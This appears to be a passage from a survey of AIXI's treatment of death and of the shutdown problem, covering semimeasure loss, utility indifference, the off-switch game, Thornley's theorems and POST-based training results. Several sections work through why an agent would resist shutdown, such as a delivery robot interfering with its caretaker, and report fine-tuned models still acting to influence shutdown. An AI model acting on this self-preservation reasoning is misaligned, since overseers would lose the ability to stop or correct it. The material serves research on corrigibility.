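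"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death as the absence of a next percept. In this theory, an agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The probabilities that a semimeasure ν assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one, and the shortfall, called the semimeasure loss L, is the probability of death under ν. L is the real chance of dying at this step if ν is the true environment, and AIXI's estimate of that chance if ν is AIXI's mixture of hypotheses. The definition is general because for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

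Campbell had already proposed something similar for pure prediction. He imagines a black box that falls to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. Someone who knows nothing about the box should consider three possibilities at each step: a 0, a 1, or no more symbols ever. Campbell assigns the missing probability to the third possibility.

Martin and his co-authors also prove that this kind of death is equivalent to an absorbing state with zero reward. To any environment with missing probability, they add a "death percept" that has probability L and reward zero, and that repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities then add to 1, and every policy keeps its old value, because the death percept adds only zeros to the sum of rewards. Meulemans and colleagues also use an extra symbol to hold missing probability.

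AIXI therefore acts as if it would receive zero reward after death, although its definition doesn't include death. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without an explicit representation of it.

### Rewards above and below zero

Whether zero is a good or a bad result depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment and has nothing to learn. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, AIμ takes it. The proof is short. Certain death is worth exactly 0, while the best alternative is worth more than 0 in the first case and less in the second. (The theorems leave out situations in which every action is worth 0.)

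An environment that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call "perilous" shows how this works when death is only a risk. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 but ends the run half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts with a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the agent always chooses the risky action, it has a 1/2ᵗ chance of receiving the reward at step t, so this policy is worth

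2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The agent therefore takes the safe action. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes them to −2 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky policy −1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent takes the risky action at every step.

If every run were endless, subtracting the same amount from every reward would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Here the safe policy loses 3 points but the risky one loses only 1, because the agent expects to be dead for two-thirds of the weighted steps and death still has a reward of 0. Designers could prevent the reversal by adding a death percept and lowering its reward to −3 as well. The risky policy would then be worth 2/3 − 3 = −7/3, and the agent would choose the safe policy again.

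The agent's preference can switch from the safe policy to the risky one even when all rewards are positive. Subtracting 0.6 from the original rewards leaves 0.4 for the safe action and 1.4 for the risky one. The safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky policy about 0.47, so the agent accepts a 50% chance of death at every step. This is consistent with the first theorem, which covers only certain death.

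Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a "tripwire". An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem. They also warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ideal ones in their theorems.

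### Growing sure of safety by surviving

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, "no risk" and "10% risk of death per step", which otherwise predict the same percepts. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 steps the odds are about 0.12 to 1 (0.9²⁰), so its belief in the risky hypothesis has fallen from 50% to about 11%, and its estimated chance of dying at the next step from 5% to about 1.1%. These figures are the same whichever hypothesis is true, because only an agent that has survived can calculate them.

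The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly. If 500 agents start in the risky world and 500 in the safe one, about 61 of those in the risky world survive 20 steps. The survivors' 11% probability of being in the risky world is therefore well calibrated, since 61 of the 561 are there. But each of those 61 agents estimates its risk at about a ninth of its true level.

An agent that does not know its hazard rate also lowers its estimate of that rate as it survives, but it can never learn from its own death, which would rule out the hypothesis of no risk. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. If the agent were instead comparing no risk with a 10% risk of getting stuck, it could rule out "no risk" after getting stuck once.

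Their general result compares any risky environment μ with a safe twin, μ_norm, made by normalising μ's probabilities at each step. The twin makes the same predictions as μ about what comes next, provided the agent sees anything. Whatever the agent observes, the ratio of its belief in μ to its belief in μ_norm never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that is risky under μ. Watching an anvil crush an identical machine would not raise AIXI's belief in μ relative to μ_norm, because both predict that sight equally well, apart from any risk to AIXI itself at that step.

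The estimated risk can still rise in another way, when an observation rules out a harmless environment. Suppose the delivery robot assigns an 80% probability to being in a harmless building, 10% to being in one with a 10% risk of death per step, and 10% to being in the safe twin of that dangerous building. Its estimated risk is 1%. It then reads a warning sign that would not exist in the harmless building. The other two possibilities now have nearly equal probabilities, and the estimated risk rises to 4.7%.

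Survival can also make the agent turn down protection it needs. Suppose the agent from the first example starts with even odds and would lose 100 points by dying. Protection for one step is worth 5 points to the agent at the start and 1.1 points after 20 unprotected steps. If it is then offered protection for 2 points, it declines, even though protection is worth 10 points in the risky world. If the same offer had been open from the start, the agent would have bought protection at every step. It would have faced no risk, so it would have learned nothing from surviving and its odds would have stayed even.

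The long-run theorem states that if the true environment μ is computable and risky, so that μ ≠ μ_norm, then for any infinite sequence of actions,

L_ξ(h, aₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with μ-probability 1,

where L_ξ is the loss of AIXI's mixture ξ, h is the history before step t, and aₜ is the action at that step. "With μ-probability 1" means that the exceptions together have a probability of zero under the true environment. The proof requires the Solomonoff prior, AIXI's weighting of hypotheses by length. AIXI's estimate also goes to zero if the environment is safe, so in the long run it reaches the same conclusion in both cases.

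If the risk of death is constant, say 10% at every step, the agent is certain to die eventually. Endless histories then have a μ-probability of zero, so the theorem's claim about their limit is empty. But the proof also bounds the total gap between the predictions of ξ and μ_norm, averaged over histories generated by μ_norm. When the risk is constant, survivors see exactly these histories. Because the total is bounded, the average gap must shrink towards zero over time, and survivors' estimates of their own risk tend to shrink with it.

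### The untried cliff

This convergence applies only to the actions AIXI actually takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI can always choose between a safe action and jumping off a cliff, which kills it, and it never jumps. Along the path it takes, the environment where the jump is fatal has no missing probability and makes the same predictions as an otherwise identical environment where the jump is safe, so surviving is not evidence for either one. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", meaning that it can become almost certain it will go on living while still believing that the jump would kill it.

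AIXI's caution here depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose staying on the cliff is worth 100 points, and jumping is worth 150 if it is harmless and nothing if it is fatal. If AIXI assigns probability p to the jump being fatal, jumping has an expected value of 150(1 − p), so AIXI jumps if p is below 1/3. If it starts with p = 0.3, it jumps, and dies if the jump is fatal. If it starts with p = 0.4 and gets no other evidence about the jump, it stays on the cliff forever and never revises p, even if the jump is harmless.

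### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. Suppose a program outputs 1,000 percepts and then stops. It can be read as describing a world in which the agent's percepts end after step 1,000, or as a model that works for 1,000 steps and then fails to predict anything. On the second reading, the missing probability is a gap in the agent's predictions.

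The gap defines a set of distributions of the kind that imprecise probability uses. The *core* of a semimeasure ν is the set of all ordinary probability distributions p such that

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

Each distribution in the core divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. In Campbell's example, the probability of a 0 after 010 ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of a 1 ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. Normalisation picks out one member of this set, which gives 3/4 to a 0 and 1/4 to a 1. On the death reading, the probabilities are 1/2 for a 0, 1/6 for a 1 and 1/3 for the end of the sequence.

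An agent that uses a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing between policies. Wyeth and Hutter examine the *Choquet integral*, which assigns a value to a non-negative utility function u by summing over every threshold b:

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 to ∞.

When the utility is bounded, this equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core gives:

V = min E_p[u], over all p in core(ν).

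The calculation is pessimistic because it assigns all the missing probability to the worst possible continuations. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case.

If rewards are never negative and zero is one of the possible rewards, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value then equals AIXI's standard value function. Both readings therefore lead to the same decisions, so we can't tell from AIXI's behaviour which is correct.

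The death reading and the Choquet value can lead to different decisions in the perilous environment. Under the risky policy, predictions are missing for two-thirds of the weighted steps. The death reading counts the reward on those steps as zero, while the Choquet value uses the lowest reward the agent could receive. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the Choquet value of the risky policy is 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3. The table gives the values for each method before and after subtracting 3 from every possible reward.

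| Method | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death reading | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Death reading, minus 3 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
| Choquet, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Choquet, rewards 1 and 2, minus 3 | −2 | −5/3 | Risky |
| Choquet, rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Choquet, rewards 0, 1 and 2, minus 3 | −2 | −7/3 | Safe |

The Choquet preferences never reverse, because the lowest possible reward falls along with the others. But they depend on which rewards are possible, even if neither action ever yields the lowest one. The Choquet agent is also pessimistic only about futures in which rewards keep arriving. So if the run can end, an agent that expects at least 1 point per step will choose the risky policy and collect 2/3 on average, when it could have had 1.

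Wyeth and Hutter aim more broadly to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. Designers must then choose an interpretation, because the death reading requires them to assign a utility to every history that breaks off, while the Choquet approach requires utilities only for endless histories. The Choquet approach also has the technical advantage that its value can be approximated from below if the probabilities and the utility function can be, provided the utility function is non-negative and continuous. Under the death reading, this approximation may not be possible when some rewards are negative.

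The two researchers say they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They admit that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be a better answer. Wyeth adds in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note introducing the paper, that this early conference version lacks complete proofs and that its implications for rationality need further study.

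### Whether the missing probability represents death

Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter studied, provides some evidence for the ignorance reading. It needs normalisation to learn reliably that its percepts copy its actions in an environment where they do. That environment never stops, so any probability joint AIXI assigned to an ending was misplaced. The result is little evidence about environments that can stop. Campbell points out that a normalised predictor assigns no probability to an ending and loses its guarantee of accuracy if the output might end.

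Interpreting semimeasure loss as the probability of death also makes it hard to explain where the loss occurs. The instruction "stop after step 1,024" can be shorter than "stop after step 1,387", because 1,024 is a power of 2. Programs that describe the robot's world and then stop can therefore produce more loss after step 1,024, even if the robot is in no more danger then. A program can also represent the robot's destruction without stopping, by outputting a black image and zero reward forever after the anvil falls. If AIXI believed that program and expected positive rewards if the anvil didn't fall, it would avoid the anvil even though the program has no semimeasure loss.

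Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal requirement for obtaining a class of predictors that contains its own mixture. He asks why one would not encode a possible end of the universe in the sequence itself. He also notes that if the mixture need not be computable, one could mix only the computable predictors that never stop. AIXI is uncomputable anyway, so one could define a version of it this way. Its semimeasure loss would always be zero, but it could still have hypotheses in which a falling anvil is followed by darkness and zero reward. This makes it hard to argue that the loss contains everything AIXI can represent about its own destruction.

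Even so, if the loss is read as the probability of death, it passes most of the tests for a self-model. AIXI uses it to choose actions, and it applies to actions AIXI has never taken, such as jumping off the cliff. It can be wrong, and AIXI can correct it using evidence such as a warning sign, though never using its own death. It also concerns the agent's own future, because it is the probability that the agent's percepts will stop. But it contains no information about what would stop them or about the machine that receives them. It is therefore at most a model of termination, and AIXI needs other hypotheses to connect that termination with damage to a particular computer.

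The loss lets AIXI's formula represent an ending, contrary to one simple complaint about AIXI. If a hypothesis predicts that the percepts will stop, AIXI counts no reward after that point, however well it expects to choose. But the loss does not account for damage that leaves the agent running. If the anvil destroyed half the robot's memory and left it making poor decisions, percepts would keep arriving and the loss could be zero, so AIXI would still expect to choose well.

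The loss also doesn't overcome Bensinger's objection that AIXI could watch an anvil crush an identical machine without learning that its own percepts can end. AIXI can learn a great deal about anvils and computers from observation. But for each hypothesis in which the anvil ends AIXI's percepts, there is an otherwise identical one in which they continue, and watching other machines cannot raise the weight of the first relative to the second. Whether AIXI drops the anvil on its own computer therefore depends heavily on the initial weights of those hypotheses.

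## Whether an agent that models its shutdown will resist it

An agent that can estimate the chance that its run will end may also be able to change that chance. People usually decide when to switch a machine off, so researchers have asked whether an agent that predicts its shutdown would try to stop them. Many researchers think a wide range of goals would give it a reason to. But predicting shutdown is not enough to make an agent resist it, and most proposals for agents that accept shutdown remove another condition that the argument depends on.

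### The argument in four premises

Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a machine may protect itself even if nobody has programmed it to value its own existence, because self-preservation helps with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong took a first step towards formalising what makes an agent open to correction. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

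The argument for resistance has four premises:

1. The agent predicts that people may shut it down.
2. It predicts that its own actions can change the chance of this.
3. It prefers the results of continuing to the results of shutting down.
4. It acts on that preference when the cost is small enough.

If all four are true and the agent can lower the chance of shutdown through an action that gains it more than it loses, it takes that action. Suppose the delivery robot's remaining round is worth 40 points, and there is a 50% chance that the caretaker will switch the robot off before the round starts. The robot can lower that chance to 10% by interfering, which would use up 3 points. Leaving the caretaker alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, and interfering has an expected value of 0.9 × 40 − 3 = 33 points, so the robot interferes.

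Now suppose that a second robot would finish the round just as well, and that the first robot's reward counts parcels delivered by either of them. Continuing is then worth no more to the first robot than shutting down, so it won't give up a single point to prevent shutdown. If finishing the round would instead reduce its reward by 5 points, and no other robot would take over, it would do better to shut down. The robot has the same accurate model of the caretaker in all three cases, so a model of shutdown doesn't by itself give an agent a motive.

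An agent without such a model can also learn to avoid being stopped, as the one landing the simulated spacecraft did. An agent that fits the four premises can work out the effect of an action it has never tried, which makes its behaviour harder to anticipate.

### Whether most goals favour continuing

Omohundro's reasoning supports the third premise only if real agents will have the goals that favour continuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, and that surviving can help with one while hurting another. If the delivery robot loses 20 points for acting against the caretaker's wishes, interfering is worth only 13 points and the robot leaves the caretaker alone. Predicting resistance therefore requires knowing the agent's goals and how much weight each has.

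Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to avoid this problem by counting goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they consider an agent that has performed perfectly in training and then meets a new situation. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states it has never visited. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any reward function that fits the training and makes shutdown the best action in the new situation.
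2. Swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some unvisited state that the agent could keep returning to.
3. The new reward function fits the training equally well, because the agent visited neither state.
4. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, shutdown is no longer the best action under the new function.

Each unvisited state of this kind allows a different swap, so with nine of them, at most one in ten of the reward functions that fit the training can favour shutdown.

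The count predicts behaviour only if training is about equally likely to produce each of these reward functions. Thorstad finds this implausible, since modern systems learn general features and apply them to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what holds for most ways of rearranging an agent's values is weak evidence of how an agent with particular values will behave. The counting argument is a reason to worry about agents whose goals are more or less arbitrary outside their training, but it is much weaker for an agent that has had a lot of practice in stopping when asked.

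### Keeping shutdown out of what the agent learns

If an agent never learns that people can shut it down, the first premise is false. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no knowledge of shutdown and no way to prevent it. But companies are now trying to build agents that understand the wider world, and such an agent would probably learn that it can be shut down.

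"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, deals with agents that people interrupt and then allow to continue. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises their concern, an agent that people often interrupt may learn to avoid interruptions by disabling the button used to interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, and they examine which learning methods are unaffected by such changes.

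Two standard methods differ here. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they update the value of that action towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s′, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value, even if it takes a different one.

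Suppose the delivery robot can use the loading bay, where a delivery earns 10 points, or a side door, where it earns 7. Half the time, a colleague takes over at the entrance to the bay and steers the robot away, so it earns nothing. Without discounting, Sarsa assigns arriving at the bay a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so the robot switches to the side door and avoids the colleague. Q-learning assigns it a value of 10, because it uses the value of the best action there, which is never to steer away, and the robot keeps coming back. Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa removes the colleague's influence by replacing the forced action with the one the robot's own policy would have chosen. The colleague must still let the robot through often enough for it to learn the bay's value.

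This result covers overrides, after which the agent continues. If the colleague instead switches the robot off and the software records a termination, the target is just r under either method, and a Q-learner will learn to avoid the bay too. An agent that plans with a world model might also learn about the colleague the same way it learns about doors and lifts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that Orseau and Armstrong answer a different question from theirs. Safe interruptibility ensures that interruptions don't disturb learning, but doesn't show that the best policy lets people turn the agent off.

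Designers can make the second premise false by putting the switch beyond the agent's reach. This becomes harder to guarantee as they give agents web browsers, robot limbs and ways to talk to people. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) mentions an earlier suggestion to make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible. That would put a false belief into the agent's self-model, and the designers would have to keep the agent from correcting it.

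### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong proposed removing the preference in the third premise with a method now known as *utility indifference*. It adds a correcting term to the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing. The delivery robot would receive 40 points when the caretaker switches it off, the same as its expected score for the round. Leaving the caretaker alone is then worth 40 points whatever the caretaker decides, and interfering is worth 37.

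The correction has to be exact. If the robot receives 45 points for a shutdown, it gains 5 points from each shutdown and will give up as many as 2.5 points to raise the chance of shutdown from 50% to 100%. If it receives 35, it will give up as many as 2 points to lower the chance from 50% to 10%.

Even an exact correction gives the robot no reason to maintain its off switch. If a wire comes loose and the robot would lose one point by repairing it, the robot will leave it broken, although a corrigible agent should tend to repair it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and his co-authors found that the robot becomes, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

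Compensation also makes the robot plan badly for shutdowns it can predict. Suppose it has an urgent parcel worth 10 points and an ordinary one worth 4, and it loses one point for a detour if it delivers the urgent one first. There is a 90% chance that the caretaker will switch it off between the two deliveries. An uncompensated robot expects 10 − 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points from delivering the urgent parcel first and 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 from the other order. The compensated robot receives the value of the second delivery even if it is switched off before making it, so it compares 13 points with 14. It delivers the ordinary parcel first and probably leaves the urgent one undelivered.

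### The off-switch game

An agent might have reason to allow its own shutdown if it is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a game with one robot and one person. The robot aims to maximise U, the value of its actions to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

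Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and never makes a mistake, they will allow it only when it is worth +10. Waiting for the person's decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot should leave its off switch working.

For a person who always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best option is

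Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. In the example, the two terms are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. This only works if the shutdown depends on U. If lightning, rather than a person, might switch the robot off, the robot learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is never better than the best of its other two options.

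People make mistakes, and a confident robot may not put up with them. Suppose the probability that the action is worth +10 rises to 0.95. Acting at once is now worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 points. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.05 × 20 × ε = 9.5 − 10.5ε.

The value of waiting falls below 8.5 when ε is above 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. With a probability of 0.6, waiting was worth 6 − 14ε, so the robot would have waited for anyone who made the wrong decision less than 43% of the time. The robot's reason to wait therefore weakens as it becomes surer of its goal. If it is certain, it will wait only for someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

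Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the team's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot that is too certain, and knows the person to be irrational, has less reason to allow shutdown, while one that is too uncertain consults the person too often to be useful.

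The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. Ryan Carey showed in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018) that programmers' mistakes can also remove the incentive to obey. For instance, if they leave every harmful outcome out of the robot's hypotheses, the robot will be certain that the action is good and will interpret any attempt to stop it as an error. Ordinary updating can't add the missing possibility, just as it couldn't add the turnstile that the delivery robot had never considered.

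Sven Neth gives two further reasons in "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025). An AI agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The first reason matters because the theorem relies on the fact that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off. Agents that choose by other rules can turn information down. An agent that uses sets of probabilities, for example, might pay to avoid learning that two coins landed the same way up. The second reason undermines the link between the person's decision and U. If the robot thinks people often press the switch for reasons unrelated to the value of its action, it learns little from a press.

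### Three theorems about the shutdown button

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that make precise why such an agent is hard to design. They concern *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and *lotteries*, which assign each possible trajectory a probability based on the agent's beliefs. An agent "weakly prefers" X to Y if it prefers X or is indifferent between them.

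In the setting of the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers its probability, or try to cause one, which raises it. The choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step in each possible state, and uses these predictions to evaluate its current actions.
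3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent a press, tried to cause one or left the button alone.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two parts of a lottery makes no difference to the agent if it is indifferent between those parts.
5. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
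6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after it.

The second theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*, which requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then the lotteries it prefers to X are the same ones it prefers to Y, and the lotteries it likes less than X are the same ones it likes less than Y.

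This makes it hard for an agent not to care when it shuts down. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. For each short run, there is at most one long run where the agent lacks a preference between the two, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. By the first theorem, it will often have a reason to interfere with the button.

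The third theorem deals with cost. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. Let ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ be a trajectory with utility i at an earlier step and j at a later one, where a, b and c are the utilities at the other steps. The agent is *patient* in this case if, for some positive e and some k and l, it would give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one, but would not accept an extra e at the earlier step if that lost it le later. For every case in which the agent is patient, at least one of the following is true:

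- It prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩.
- It prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

In the first case, the agent would accept a loss of e to avoid a later shutdown, and in the second it would accept a loss of e to bring one about. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. For example, a useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also regards a step without discoveries as no better or worse than being shut down, it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find 101 later.

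The theorem counts against replies that deny the fourth premise by penalising interference. Designers could make the agent impatient, but this would also make it less useful. They could train it to dislike touching the button, which would break the third condition of the first theorem. Thornley warns that the resulting aversion might cover only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or might be too weak when the agent has an unusually large amount to gain. *The Law of Stop* (Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, 2025) argues that the penalty should be infinitely larger than any value the task could have. That would make the aversion strong enough, but it would not help the agent recognise new kinds of interference.

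Thorstad questions whether agents would meet the third condition. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop when asked. A request is evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want is not indifferent between complying and resisting. Thornley expects it to be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an imperfect agent could still care enough to stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe. The theorem remains valid for agents that meet its conditions, so the disagreement is about what kind of agents training will produce.

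### No preference between long and short runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up Completeness. The agent should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). It prefers five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short run and any long one.

Under POST, an agent has no preference between a short run with five facts and a long run with five, even if the long run gains a sixth. An agent that was indifferent in the usual sense would then prefer the long run. When an agent under POST can choose the length of its run with certainty, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

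In most real situations, the agent can only change the probability of each length. Thornley proves that, together with some further conditions, POST implies a rule called Neutrality, under which the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. A stronger version, Neutrality+, applies to options that could lead to the same set of lengths and ranks each option X by

Σ u(X | l), summed over every possible length l,

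where u(X | l) is the utility of X if the run has length l. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the lengths. As Cullen and colleagues explain, the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the chance of shutdown at any step.

Suppose an agent has to write a summary of a legal case. The summary will score 3 points if the agent is shut down early, which has a 65% chance of happening, and 9 points if it is shut down late, which has a 35% chance. The expected score is 5.1. The agent could spend some of its time raising the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this would lower the two scores to 1 and 7, for an expected score of 5.5. An agent that maximises expected score would do this. A neutral agent would not, because its work would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

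To train such agents, researchers use a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats the same length. The agent goes through a series of identical tasks, and in the ith task it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often it has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, c is its score and m is the best possible score for that length. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in its first four tasks, a perfect fifth task is worth 0.81 if it is long and 1.23 if it is short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then work as well as possible.

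In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested this reward on very simple agents in a grid. Cullen and colleagues then used neural networks, which collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. Two measures summarise the results. "Neutrality" is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time. "Usefulness" is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for its chosen length.

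The team reran part of the work after finding that the order of the options had affected its earlier results with language models. *Towards shutdownable agents*, updated in October 2026, reports neutrality of 0.75 and 0.77 for two training algorithms on grids the agents had not seen, compared with 0 for agents trained on an ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, 11% and 17% higher than with the ordinary reward. The researchers suggest that choosing at random helped prevent the agents from memorising the training grids.

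They also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written tasks in which a model chose when to be shut down and how well to work. On new tasks, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 under an ordinary reward, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. The harder test used problems that did not appear in training, like the legal summary. The table shows how often each model gave something up to change the chances of shutdown, first on the main test and then on one where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

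| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The new reward moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown at least about two-thirds of the time. Random answering probably doesn't explain the change, because two models fell below 50% when the gain was small, and all four chose to influence shutdown at least 95% of the time when this improved their work at one length without making it worse at the other. But the models only picked options in a written scenario, so the results don't show what they would do if someone were about to switch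 them off.

Thorstad objects that this kind of training reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect two. An ordinary agent gets two coins, while a neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still average only 50.5. The "usefulness" score leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that its measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still be useful in the everyday sense in the wider world, where they can rarely fix the length of a run with certainty and so don't need to choose it at random. Nobody has yet tested that claim by experiment.

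Neutrality also does not specify what an agent should do when it can change the chance of shutdown without giving anything up. It does not stop an agent from creating other agents, either, if that seems worthwhile however long its own run lasts. The researchers reply that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. The proposal also assumes that training can instil POST more reliably than it can instil good goals. The researchers think it can, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward, but they have not yet compared the two.

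### What the self-model must contain

The proposals require different things of an agent's model of its own shutdown:

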